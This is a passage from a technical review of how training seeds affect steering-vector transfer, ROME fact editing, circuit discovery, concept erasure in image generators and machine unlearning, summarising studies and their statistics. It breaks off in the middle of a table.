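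The claim that the rotation R is *random* rests on two checks that a very orderly change can also pass. R's distance from the identity matrix was almost exactly √(2 × 512) = 32, and its eigenvalues were spread evenly, both as expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But moving every entry one place along, and the last entry to the front, also gives a distance of exactly 32 and perfectly even eigenvalues. McCann ruled out reorderings of this kind separately. Procrustes would also typically return a random-looking rotation for two unrelated sets of activations, because it always returns the best-fitting rotation, even when the fit is poor.

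Another of McCann's results seems to contradict the claim. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and matched latents across runs by their output directions in the residual stream. Without any rotation, the average cosine between a latent and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers. McCann concludes that the runs share these output directions and that only the SAE's reading directions have rotated. But both kinds of direction are in the same space, so a rotation would move both.

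If the runs' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 latents should be close to chance, which is typically a cosine of about 0.16. This is about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, because the cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512 = 0.044. The reported matches are even closer than the tuned average of 0.80 that Song and colleagues got for SAEs trained on the *same* model.

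A likely explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and training barely changed them. McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised, but used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate them. Lim and colleagues found that most of the latents they could clearly classify were still unstable after 50 million tokens. SAEs with the same starting weights and so little data could match closely regardless of what the models had learned. Repeating the comparison with a different fitting seed for each SAE would test this explanation.

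McCann also never tested a rotated steering vector, despite recommending that vectors be rotated before they are used in another run. McCann counts the failure of unrotated vectors as confirmation that rotation would work, but they would fail in the same way if the runs had nothing in common. Testing rotation directly would take little work because the nine models are public. The experiment would compare a rotated vector with an unrotated one, a randomly rotated one, and one built from scratch in the second run, and would measure whether each moved the behaviour in the intended direction.

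The results show that SAEs and steering vectors shouldn't be copied unchanged between pretraining runs, and that a rotation recovers a substantial part of what the runs share. This fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that layers from different runs still differ after allowing for rotation and stretching. Treating the difference between runs as mostly a rotation may be a good approximation for steering, but these experiments don't show that it is.

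### Vectors that cross between different models

Other researchers have tested translated steering vectors on pairs of models that differ in much more than their seed. Llama and Qwen, for example, have different designs and training data. If translation works between them, it should have a good chance of working between two models that differ only in their seed.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between models of different sizes within a family. They used least squares to fit a matrix A that turns the source model's unembeddings into the target's. Unembeddings are the vectors that the last layer compares with the final activation to score each token. Models in the same family use the same tokens, so each of 100,000 tokens provides a matched pair. Unlike a rotation, A can stretch vectors and map between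 spaces with different numbers of dimensions. To steer the target model, they added αAv to its activations, where v is the source model's steering vector and α sets the strength.

They took vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and made-up answers, from Llama 3 models with one billion and three billion weights and translated them for use in the eight-billion-weight model. In most cases, a translated vector changed the larger model's choices in much the same way as that model's own vector. They got similar results for reducing toxic text in GPT-2 models of four sizes.

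The map is fitted on the last step of the network but also works in the middle. Lee and colleagues point out that every layer adds to the residual stream, so a push towards certain tokens in an early layer partly survives to the end. This would make the method work better for behaviours that depend on particular words. The method also needs unembeddings with a similar layout in both models. These layouts correlated well across most GPT-2 and Llama 3 sizes but poorly across Gemma 2 sizes, so the method may not work in every model family.

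In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred concepts between model families. They started from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 2B whose latents already had descriptions, such as "chess-related terminology". They ran Gemma and a second model on 500,000 pieces of text, fitted a map between the SAE's latents and the second model's activations, and used the map to turn a described concept into a steering vector for the second model.

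An AI judge decided whether each steered text expressed the concept. The score is the increase in the share of texts that did, measured at the best steering strength, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. An increase from 20% to 60% would score 50, because the largest possible increase is 80 percentage points and this is half of it.

| Model and layer | Random direction | Linear regression | Correlation | Procrustes |
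|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 3 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 12 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 40.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 30 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, several layers | 1.6 | 7.2 | 48.0 | 85.1 |

Procrustes was the most consistent method, though simple correlations did slightly better at layer 12. Linear regression barely beat a random direction, although Lee and colleagues had succeeded with least squares. Puri and colleagues fitted a map from more than 16,000 latents, which gives regression far more freedom to fit noise. In a related test of finding concepts, regression got much worse when they increased the sample beyond 10,000 texts, while Procrustes kept improving. Restricting the map to rotations seems to help partly by preventing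 this overfitting, so the success of Procrustes doesn't prove that the two spaces differ by a rotation.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared a rotation with a less restricted map more directly. For each word, they calculated the direction in a middle or late layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it, which is the word's unembedding multiplied by an average of the Jacobian over many texts. They fitted maps on 6,000 words and steered with 300 others, using language models from five families. A rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. A rotation also transferred a vector for changing "dog" to "elephant" from a Llama model trained only on text to a Qwen model that processes images, making the Qwen model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

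The 92% compares two translated vectors with each other, so it doesn't mean that a translated vector has 92% of the effect of the target model's own. The result also may not apply to difference-of-means vectors, because they change differently from word directions when a space stretches. Suppose a second model stores everything as the first does, except that the first entry is twice as large. A difference of means of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A word direction of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because a given change in the first entry now has half as much effect on the output. The two kinds of vector change in the same way only if the spaces differ by a rotation and perhaps an overall change of scale. A map fitted on one kind could therefore translate the other incorrectly.

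Given these three studies, a learned map would probably transfer much of a steering vector's effect between two pretraining runs of the same recipe. The studies provide little evidence about how much the effect would vary from run to run, because each model in them comes from a single run.

Translating a steering vector rarely makes sense for a single behaviour. Braun and colleagues needed only a few hundred labelled examples for a stable vector, and building a new one in the target model takes two short passes through each example and avoids any error in the map. Translation makes more sense for moving thousands of described concepts at once, as Puri and colleagues did, or when the labelled examples are no longer available. Even then, it is worth building a few vectors directly in the target model to check how much of the effect the map has lost.

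## Edits to stored facts and to image concepts

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but developers usually do change them to replace a fact in a language model or to stop an image generator from drawing something. They nearly always edit a single public checkpoint. To edit a fact, many first search the network for where it is stored. But the best-known search method is a poor guide to which layer to edit, and related searches can find different places in the same model when the prompts or settings change. None of the studies below repeated an edit on models trained from different seeds, so they don't show how much either kind of edit depends on the training seed.

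### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits facts that have a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle". It chooses where to edit with a search called causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store its activations. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
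2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored activation for one token at one layer.
4. Do this for every token and layer, and record how much of the probability returns each time.

tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

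In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. The average effect over many facts is largest in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits layer 6 by default for every fact in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights.

The edit changes one matrix, W, in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. This matrix turns an internal activation k into an output Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which k identifies the subject and Wk holds what the model knows about it. To insert a new fact, ROME takes the subject's activation k\* and searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k\* produces v\*. The new matrix W′ acts on any activation x as follows:

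W′x = Wx + (v\* − Wk\*) · [k\*ᵀC⁻¹x] / [k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*]

C is the average of kkᵀ over a large body of ordinary text. The fraction equals 1 when x = k\*, so the edited subject gets exactly v\*. For other subjects, the output moves in the same direction by an amount that depends on how closely x resembles k\*. Because every output moves along this one direction, the edit is called a rank-one change. Of all the changes that turn k\* into v\*, it alters the outputs for ordinary text the least. The fraction has the same form as in LEACE's formula for two classes.

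Suppose k\* = (1, 1), and in ordinary text its two entries are uncorrelated, with average squares of 4 and 1. The activation (1, 0) then gets 20% of the full change and (0, 1) gets 80%. The edit depends mostly on the second entry because that entry is seldom large in ordinary text.

### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it at nine layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, even where tracing found little sign of the fact.

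The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score. Adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. In most layers, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

These figures alone overstate the case against tracing, because ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last. That one failure probably accounts for most of the variance that the choice of layer explains, which leaves little for tracing to add. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in those tests, which left tracing much more room to help, but it never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

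Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

More than one group of neurons can also be enough to change a model's answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz gave 12 selected neurons the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This usually made "Simba" more likely than "Scar", but doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

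Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. All three models were public checkpoints, and Yavuz changed their activations, not their weights.

Comparing a chosen group with random neurons doesn't show what information the group holds. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model needed these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they held anything specific to the country being asked about.

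### Does a repeated search find the same place?

Researchers use ROME to locate a layer and other methods to locate a circuit of connected components. In a very small network, they can check every possible circuit, and a great many of them work.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, each of 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers through different steps.

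Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training seeds, network sizes and logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. They counted interpretations within each network and did not compare circuits between seeds, but their result complicates such comparisons. If a search returns different circuits in two training runs, the networks may still contain the same circuits, and the search may have picked a different one each time.

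Checking every circuit in a language model is impossible, so researchers estimate how much each connection affects the answer, average the estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measure how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with replacement. The models stayed fixed, so only the fitting seed varied.

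The overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) averaged 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799, but that average covers only two of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 between resamples before calling a circuit stable.

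Much of the instability arises because each connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation exceeded the mean for many connections, so a new sample of prompts can easily change which connections are selected.

Better estimates can reduce this problem. EAP-IG, a widely used method, gradually turns an altered prompt into the original and averages the slope of the answer's score with respect to an activation at each step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each slope by how far the activation moved in that step. If an activation rises by 1 where the slope is 2, then by 9 where the slope is 0, its real contribution is 1 × 2 + 9 × 0 = 2, but multiplying the total rise by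 the average slope gives 10 × 1 = 10. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the new method's circuits overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG. This study also kept the models fixed.

Wu and colleagues also found that a model can use different circuits for different wordings of a task. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to singular or plural subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. An edit to a circuit found with one wording could therefore miss the circuit used for another. This verb-matching task was the one that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase, which may partly explain their higher figure.

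The settings of a circuit search can affect the result far more than the sample of prompts does. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed one GPT-2 small checkpoint on one task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Of 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

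The median overlap between circuits was 4%, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a tiny circuit can't overlap much with a huge one. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed even on whether they lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The random seed in this study only selected the prompts, and holding it fixed reduced the overall disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points.

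Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a remedy in *Certified Circuits*. They delete random examples from the data, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times, keeping only the components that nearly all the searches select. With high confidence, these components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. The limit was one example in their main image experiments and up to 59 in GPT-2 small. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits of an image classifier were about half the size of standard ones and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the standard circuits.

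Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds for 100 image classes and found a mean overlap of 0.973. The seeds determined only which examples to delete, and the classifier stayed the same, so the result does not show whether circuits would be similar in another training run. The high overlap is unsurprising, because averaging over 1,000 deletions removes most of the noise they cause. The 0.973 cannot be compared directly with the 0.561 for language models, because this test used image circuits and the team did not report the overlap of uncertified circuits under the same seeds.

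There is much less evidence about training seeds. Biderman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tigges and colleagues in which the general mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, but the neurons involved changed considerably. For seeds, they cite Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)*, described earlier, in which the layer containing the key heads varied between training runs.

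If stored facts move between layers in the same way, a model from another training run may not store them at ROME's default layer. Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded at many layers of GPT-J, so the edit might often work anyway. But that is a guess about other training runs, and the side effects could still differ.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates how much noise to remove, guided by the prompt. To erase a concept, developers change the network so that prompts for that concept lead to something else. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, summarise the usual aim as making this sum as small as possible:

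‖ε′(erased) − ε(target)‖² + ‖ε′(neutral) − ε(neutral)‖²

Here ε is the original network's noise estimate for a prompt and ε′ is the edited network's. The first term makes the edited network respond to the erased concept as if it were a target prompt, often an empty one. The second term keeps the network's response to a neutral prompt unchanged.

Fine-tuning methods such as ESD reduce this sum through many small weight updates. They draw random noise as they train, so their result depends on an edit seed. Closed-form methods such as UCE change only the matrices that pass the prompt to the image network. Because these matrices are linear, the best new weights can be calculated directly with an exact formula.

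In the simplest case, W is the old matrix, c is the vector for the erased concept and v is the output that should replace Wc. P is the sum of ppᵀ over the vectors p of all the concepts to preserve. Minimising ‖W′c − v‖² + Σ‖W′p − Wp‖² then gives

W′x = Wx + (v − Wc) · [cᵀP⁻¹x] / [1 + cᵀP⁻¹c]

This is almost ROME's formula. The extra 1 moves the output for c only part of the way to v, which disturbs the preserved concepts less. For example, if cᵀP⁻¹c is 9, the output moves 90% of the way. Like the deterministic unlearning methods, the calculation involves no random draws, so it always gives the same weights from the same checkpoint.

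The choice of target also affects how much the edit harms other concepts. Bui and colleagues found that replacing a concept with a close relative, such as one breed of spaniel with another, harmed other concepts least. Replacing a concept with a synonym did little harm but failed to erase the concept.

### The same seed means the same starting noise

When researchers compare images "with the same seed" before and after erasure, they usually mean the sampling seed, which sets the starting noise, not the seed used to train the generator.

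Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a large scale in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". For each prompt, they generated four images with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four with each edited version, using the same sampling seeds. They then used an image classifier to check what the images showed.

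| Generator | Erased concept appears | Other requested concepts appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 92% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% |
| SPM | 34% | 53% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% |

Every method left a substantial share of the erased concepts and damaged many others. Erasing a broad category worked even worse. When "vehicle", "animal" or "food" was erased, prompts for a member of the category, such as a car or a pizza, still produced it in at least 87% of images with every method. When a prompt asked for an erased object with some attribute next to another object, the other object also took on the attribute in 52% to 61% of images, up from 35% before the edit. For example, when "couch" was erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

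Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) also edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, but generated ten images per prompt from different sampling seeds. In their tests on visually similar objects, the erased object still appeared in 8% to 42% of images, depending on the method. For a single prompt, an erased concept can appear with some starting noises and not with others. Neither study isolates this effect, because both average over many prompts, but it affects how many images a test needs. If a quarter of starting noises bring a concept back, a test with four images will miss it 32% of the time, and a test with ten will miss it 6% of the time.

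### Other checkpoints and other seeds

Bui and colleagues came closest to testing whether side effects carry over to a separately trained generator. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 images of each of 25 kinds of object. Erasing a breed of dog mainly damaged images of other dogs, but images of oboes and bell cotes (small turrets for church bells) were damaged whichever concept was erased. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two concepts that were always damaged were bell cotes and projectors.

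Only one of the two fragile concepts was the same in both models, but in each model the fragile concepts were ones it already drew poorly before editing. In the main model, a classifier recognised bell cotes and oboes in about 60% of images before any edit, compared with nearly 100% for most other objects. Testing the unedited generator may therefore predict side effects better than a list of fragile concepts from another model. Bui and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the training seed, because the two models also differ in their training data and settings.

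Saha and colleagues report similar side effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Version 1.5 adds little evidence about training seeds, because versions 1.4 and 1.5 are both further-trained copies of version 1.2. Hase and colleagues confirmed their main result on a second language model, GPT-2 XL, which differs from GPT-J in far more than its seed.

For language models, the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million weights would allow a direct test. A team could choose facts that all ten models know and edit each fact twice per model, once at a fixed layer and once at the layer that tracing finds in that model. It could compare how often the edit works, whether it holds when someone rephrases the question, and how much it changes answers about similar subjects. Retraining Stable Diffusion several times would be expensive, but a team could train a small image generator from several seeds, erase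 the same concept from each model, and generate the same number of images with each.

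## Unlearning and the choice of starting model

Replacing a fact or erasing an image concept succeeds if the model's output changes as intended. Unlearning has a stricter standard, which is that the edited model should be like one trained without the data. Training is random, so each seed produces a different model of this kind. Success is therefore defined over training seeds, by comparing the distribution of edited models with the distribution of models trained without the data.

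### Matching two distributions

By the definition in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), unlearning is exact if the unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained without the data. Practical methods aim for a looser standard, (ε, δ)-unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it as two conditions that must hold for every set R of possible models:

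Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

For example, let R be the set of all models that recognise a particular face, and suppose 20% of models retrained without that face still recognise it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models must recognise it. So unlearning hasn't necessarily failed if a model still recognises the face, and a method that stops every model from recognising it doesn't meet the standard.

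Both probabilities are taken over all training seeds. Retraining has its own initial weights and data order, and unlearning starts from a trained model that also came from some seed. If the unlearning method is deterministic, the unlearned models differ only because their starting models differ.

The standard also depends on what the model should forget. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. If someone asks a company to delete two photographs of circles, the right comparison is a model trained on all the other circles, which will probably still recognise the deleted ones. If the aim is to remove the concept of a circle, the right comparison is a model trained without any circles.

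Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model can suggest a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does. If both groups average 50% on the forgotten images, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 3 points, two single models will differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time, even though the groups have identical distributions. If the unlearned models instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, one of them can still match a retrained model exactly by chance. Estimating the 20% in the face example to within 3 points would take about 680 models in each group, and that would check only one set R. Experiments can therefore refute a claim of (ε, δ)-unlearning, but establishing it takes a mathematical proof.

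In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) applied this standard in a NeurIPS competition with nearly 1,200 teams. The best entries beat existing methods, and their ranking stayed stable under several versions of the evaluation. But Lanyon and colleagues point out that the organisers used only one training seed in their experiments, although they noted that a valid analysis should average over seeds. The ranking was therefore shown to be stable only for unlearning from one trained model.

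Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the claim without varying the training seed. They fix the initial weights and the data order, and set aside some batches as candidates for forgetting. In each run, they train a model on a random half of these batches plus the other data, make it unlearn that half, and then guess from the unlearned model which batches it was trained on. If the guesses beat chance by enough, they give a lower bound on ε.

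Methods with a mathematical guarantee gave very small limits, so the audit did not contradict their guarantees. Methods without one, including gradient ascent, often gave limits above 50. At 50, some outcome is at least e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Fixing the seed makes the test demanding, because random differences between models can't hide traces of the data. The test doesn't measure how much a method's ordinary scores would vary between training runs.

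### Three ways to make a model forget

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to lower the average of log π(y|x) over the data to forget, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. This logarithm has no lower limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point, and long runs ruin the model.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It minimises the average of

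−(2/β) × log σ(−β log(π/π₀))

where π₀ is the probability before unlearning, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and β controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating shows that its strength, relative to gradient ascent, is 2σ(β log(π/π₀)). At the start π equals π₀, so the strength is 1. With β = 1, it is down to 0.18 by the time an answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A simpler version, SimNPO, leaves out π₀.

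*Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD) requires no further training. It measures how important each weight is to a set of examples by squaring the slope of the error with respect to that weight and averaging over the examples. If a weight is much more important to the data to forget than to the data to keep, SSD shrinks it towards zero. A variant, LFSSD, rescales these comparisons within each layer so that layers with large slopes don't dominate.

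Lanyon and colleagues tested SSD and LFSSD along with three methods that briefly retrain the model. Random Labels assigns random wrong labels to the images the model should forget. UNSIR first trains the model on noise designed to damage its performance on the class it should forget, then trains it on ordinary images to repair its performance on the other classes. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the data it should forget and the original model on everything else.

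### Seventy-five classifiers, ten edits each

In the 75-seed experiment described earlier, Lanyon and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, from random initial weights on two datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and CIFAR-20 groups the same classes into 20 broader ones.

In the whole-class test, a classifier had to forget one of its classes. This test covered five classes in each dataset. In the subclass test, a CIFAR-20 classifier had to forget a narrower class within one of its broad classes, and this test covered five subclasses. The correct behavior after forgetting is less obvious in the subclass test, because a classifier that never saw a pickup truck may still classify one as a vehicle if it has seen buses.

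They measured accuracy on test images of the forgotten class (forget accuracy) and of the other classes (retain accuracy). The table shows the average intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance due to the training seed.

| Method | Forget, whole class | Retain, whole class | Forget, subclass | Retain, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| LFSSD, original code | no variation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
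| Bad Teacher | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| UNSIR | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Random Labels | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The training seed accounted for more than half of the variance in 11 of the 19 figures. The edit seed mattered more for Random Labels in every column, for UNSIR's retain accuracy in the whole-class test but not the subclass test, and for Bad Teacher's forget accuracy in both tests.

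Even then, as the earlier formulas imply, adding models reduces the standard error more than adding edits of the same model, if there is enough compute to train them. In the subclass test, Random Labels' forget accuracy had a variance of 7.2 between models and 43.4 between edits of one model. Averaging ten edits of one model gives a standard error of √(7.2 + 4.34) = 3.4 points, while editing ten models once each gives √(50.6/10) = 2.2 points.

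The ICC shows where the variation comes from, but not whether it is large enough to matter. The next table therefore shows the number of models needed to estimate average accuracy to within 1 point with 95% confidence, assuming the best number of edits per model, which was between one and five. "Corrected" refers to new versions of SSD and LFSSD.

| Method | Forget, whole class | Retain, whole class | Forget, subclass | Retain, subclass |
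|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 2 | 494 | 27 | 92 |
| SSD, corrected | 1,749 | 358 | 1,134 | 3 |
| LFSSD, original code | 1 | 43 | 1 | 43 |
| LFSSD, corrected | 1 | 1 | 168 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 12 | 1 | 43 | 1 |
| UNSIR | 184 | 1 | 160 | 5 |
| Random Labels | 1 | 1 | 56 | 1 |

These are averages over the forgotten classes, and many of the larger ones have a standard deviation across classes as large as the average. UNSIR's average of 184, for example, has a standard deviation of 213. A team therefore can't use these averages with much confidence to plan a study of another class.

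One model would have been enough for many combinations, but a team can find this out only by training several. The number needed also depends on the measure. In the whole-class test, one UNSIR model is enough to estimate retain accuracy (accuracy on the other classes), but estimating forget accuracy to the same precision takes 184. Reporting only retain accuracy would therefore make UNSIR look far more reproducible than it is.

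Lanyon and colleagues also trained a simple search-ranking model on simulated clicks, using ten seeds. Performance after unlearning again varied much more between training seeds than between repeated edits of a single model.

### A correction that moved the variation

The original SSD code should always give the same result on the same model, but its result changes with the edit seed. The seed determines how the images are shuffled into batches, and the code averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them, when it should square each image's gradient first. If two images have gradients of 3 and −3 for a weight, the weight's correct importance is (9 + 9)/2 = 9, but the code computes 0 if they share a batch.

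The corrected versions of SSD and LFSSD are deterministic, so their ICC is 1 wherever models differ at all, regardless of how reliable the methods are. Corrected LFSSD has an ICC of 1 for retain accuracy in the whole-class test, even though its standard deviation there is only about 0.25 points.

Lanyon and colleagues report that the correction made results more stable across training seeds and closer to those of retrained models, but their figures for SSD are mixed. In the subclass test, the standard deviation of retain accuracy between models fell from about 4.8 points to 0.8. The standard deviation of forget accuracy rose, from about 2.5 points to 17 in the subclass test and from 0.3 to 21 in the whole-class test.

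The settings may be the cause, because the team kept the ones chosen for the faulty code. Slopes probably cancel out less within a single class than across a mixed batch of retained images. The faulty code would then underestimate how important weights are to the retained images and shrink too many weights. After the correction, the same threshold would select fewer weights to shrink, perhaps too few to make every model forget. Lanyon and colleagues advise retuning the method but haven't done so, so the results for the 1,749 models in the table come from SSD with settings that weren't tuned for the corrected code.

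### Five fine-tuned language models

Lanyon and colleagues ran a smaller test on the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it with five seeds on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made each copy forget 1% of the data. All five copies came from one pretraining run, so the results concern only fine-tuning seeds.

With some methods, including gradient ascent, scores for both forgetting and general ability differed widely between the copies, and some scores covered nearly the whole possible range. But the team edited each copy only once per method, so this spread combines the effects of the fine-tuning seed and the edit seed.

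The forgetting score is itself noisy. It is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. If two independent samples come from identical distributions, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The samples here aren't independent, because they use the same questions, but even a perfect method could score quite differently from one copy to the next. A high p-value also means only that the test detected no difference, which is weak evidence of a match when there are few questions.

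### Models that saw the same data in a different order

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, October 2025) argues that unlearning methods can't reliably match retraining if they use only the data to forget and ignore how the model was trained. This is a large family of methods that includes gradient ascent and NPO. Modern language models are trained in several stages, and two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. Gradient ascent then makes the models more different.

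A model with a single weight θ shows why. Suppose it predicts θ for the example to forget, and the answer it should forget is 0, so the squared error is θ². A step of gradient ascent with step size 0.05 changes θ to θ + 0.05 × 2θ = 1.1θ. If two models start at 1.0 and 1.1, the gap between them grows by 10% with every step, from 0.1 to 11.7 after 50 steps. They then can't both be within 5 of the same retrained model, because they are more than 10 apart.

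Yu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. If Δ₀ is the difference between two models' weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and the k rows of X are the inputs to forget. The forgotten answers cancel out when one model's update is subtracted from the other's. Any part of the difference that affects predictions on the inputs to forget therefore grows exponentially, while the rest stays the same.

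This algebra doesn't depend on why the models differ, so a difference caused by the training seed would grow in the same way, as long as the models make different predictions on the inputs to forget. If both fit those examples perfectly, the slope is zero and gradient ascent changes neither model.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the proof guarantees a mismatch only after enough steps, and by then gradient ascent may have ruined both models. In the one-weight example, they end at 117 and 129. The proof also requires both models to match a single retrained model, whereas the usual definition compares distributions. Retraining separately for each order of stages wouldn't help in a long unlearning run, because the retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep separating. Whether the mismatch matters in practice depends on how quickly it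 appears, and experiments are needed to measure that.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained language models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: instruction following, TOFU facts, mathematics and refusal of unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last, then unlearned it. The table shows how much gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal, so a higher number means more forgetting.

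| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
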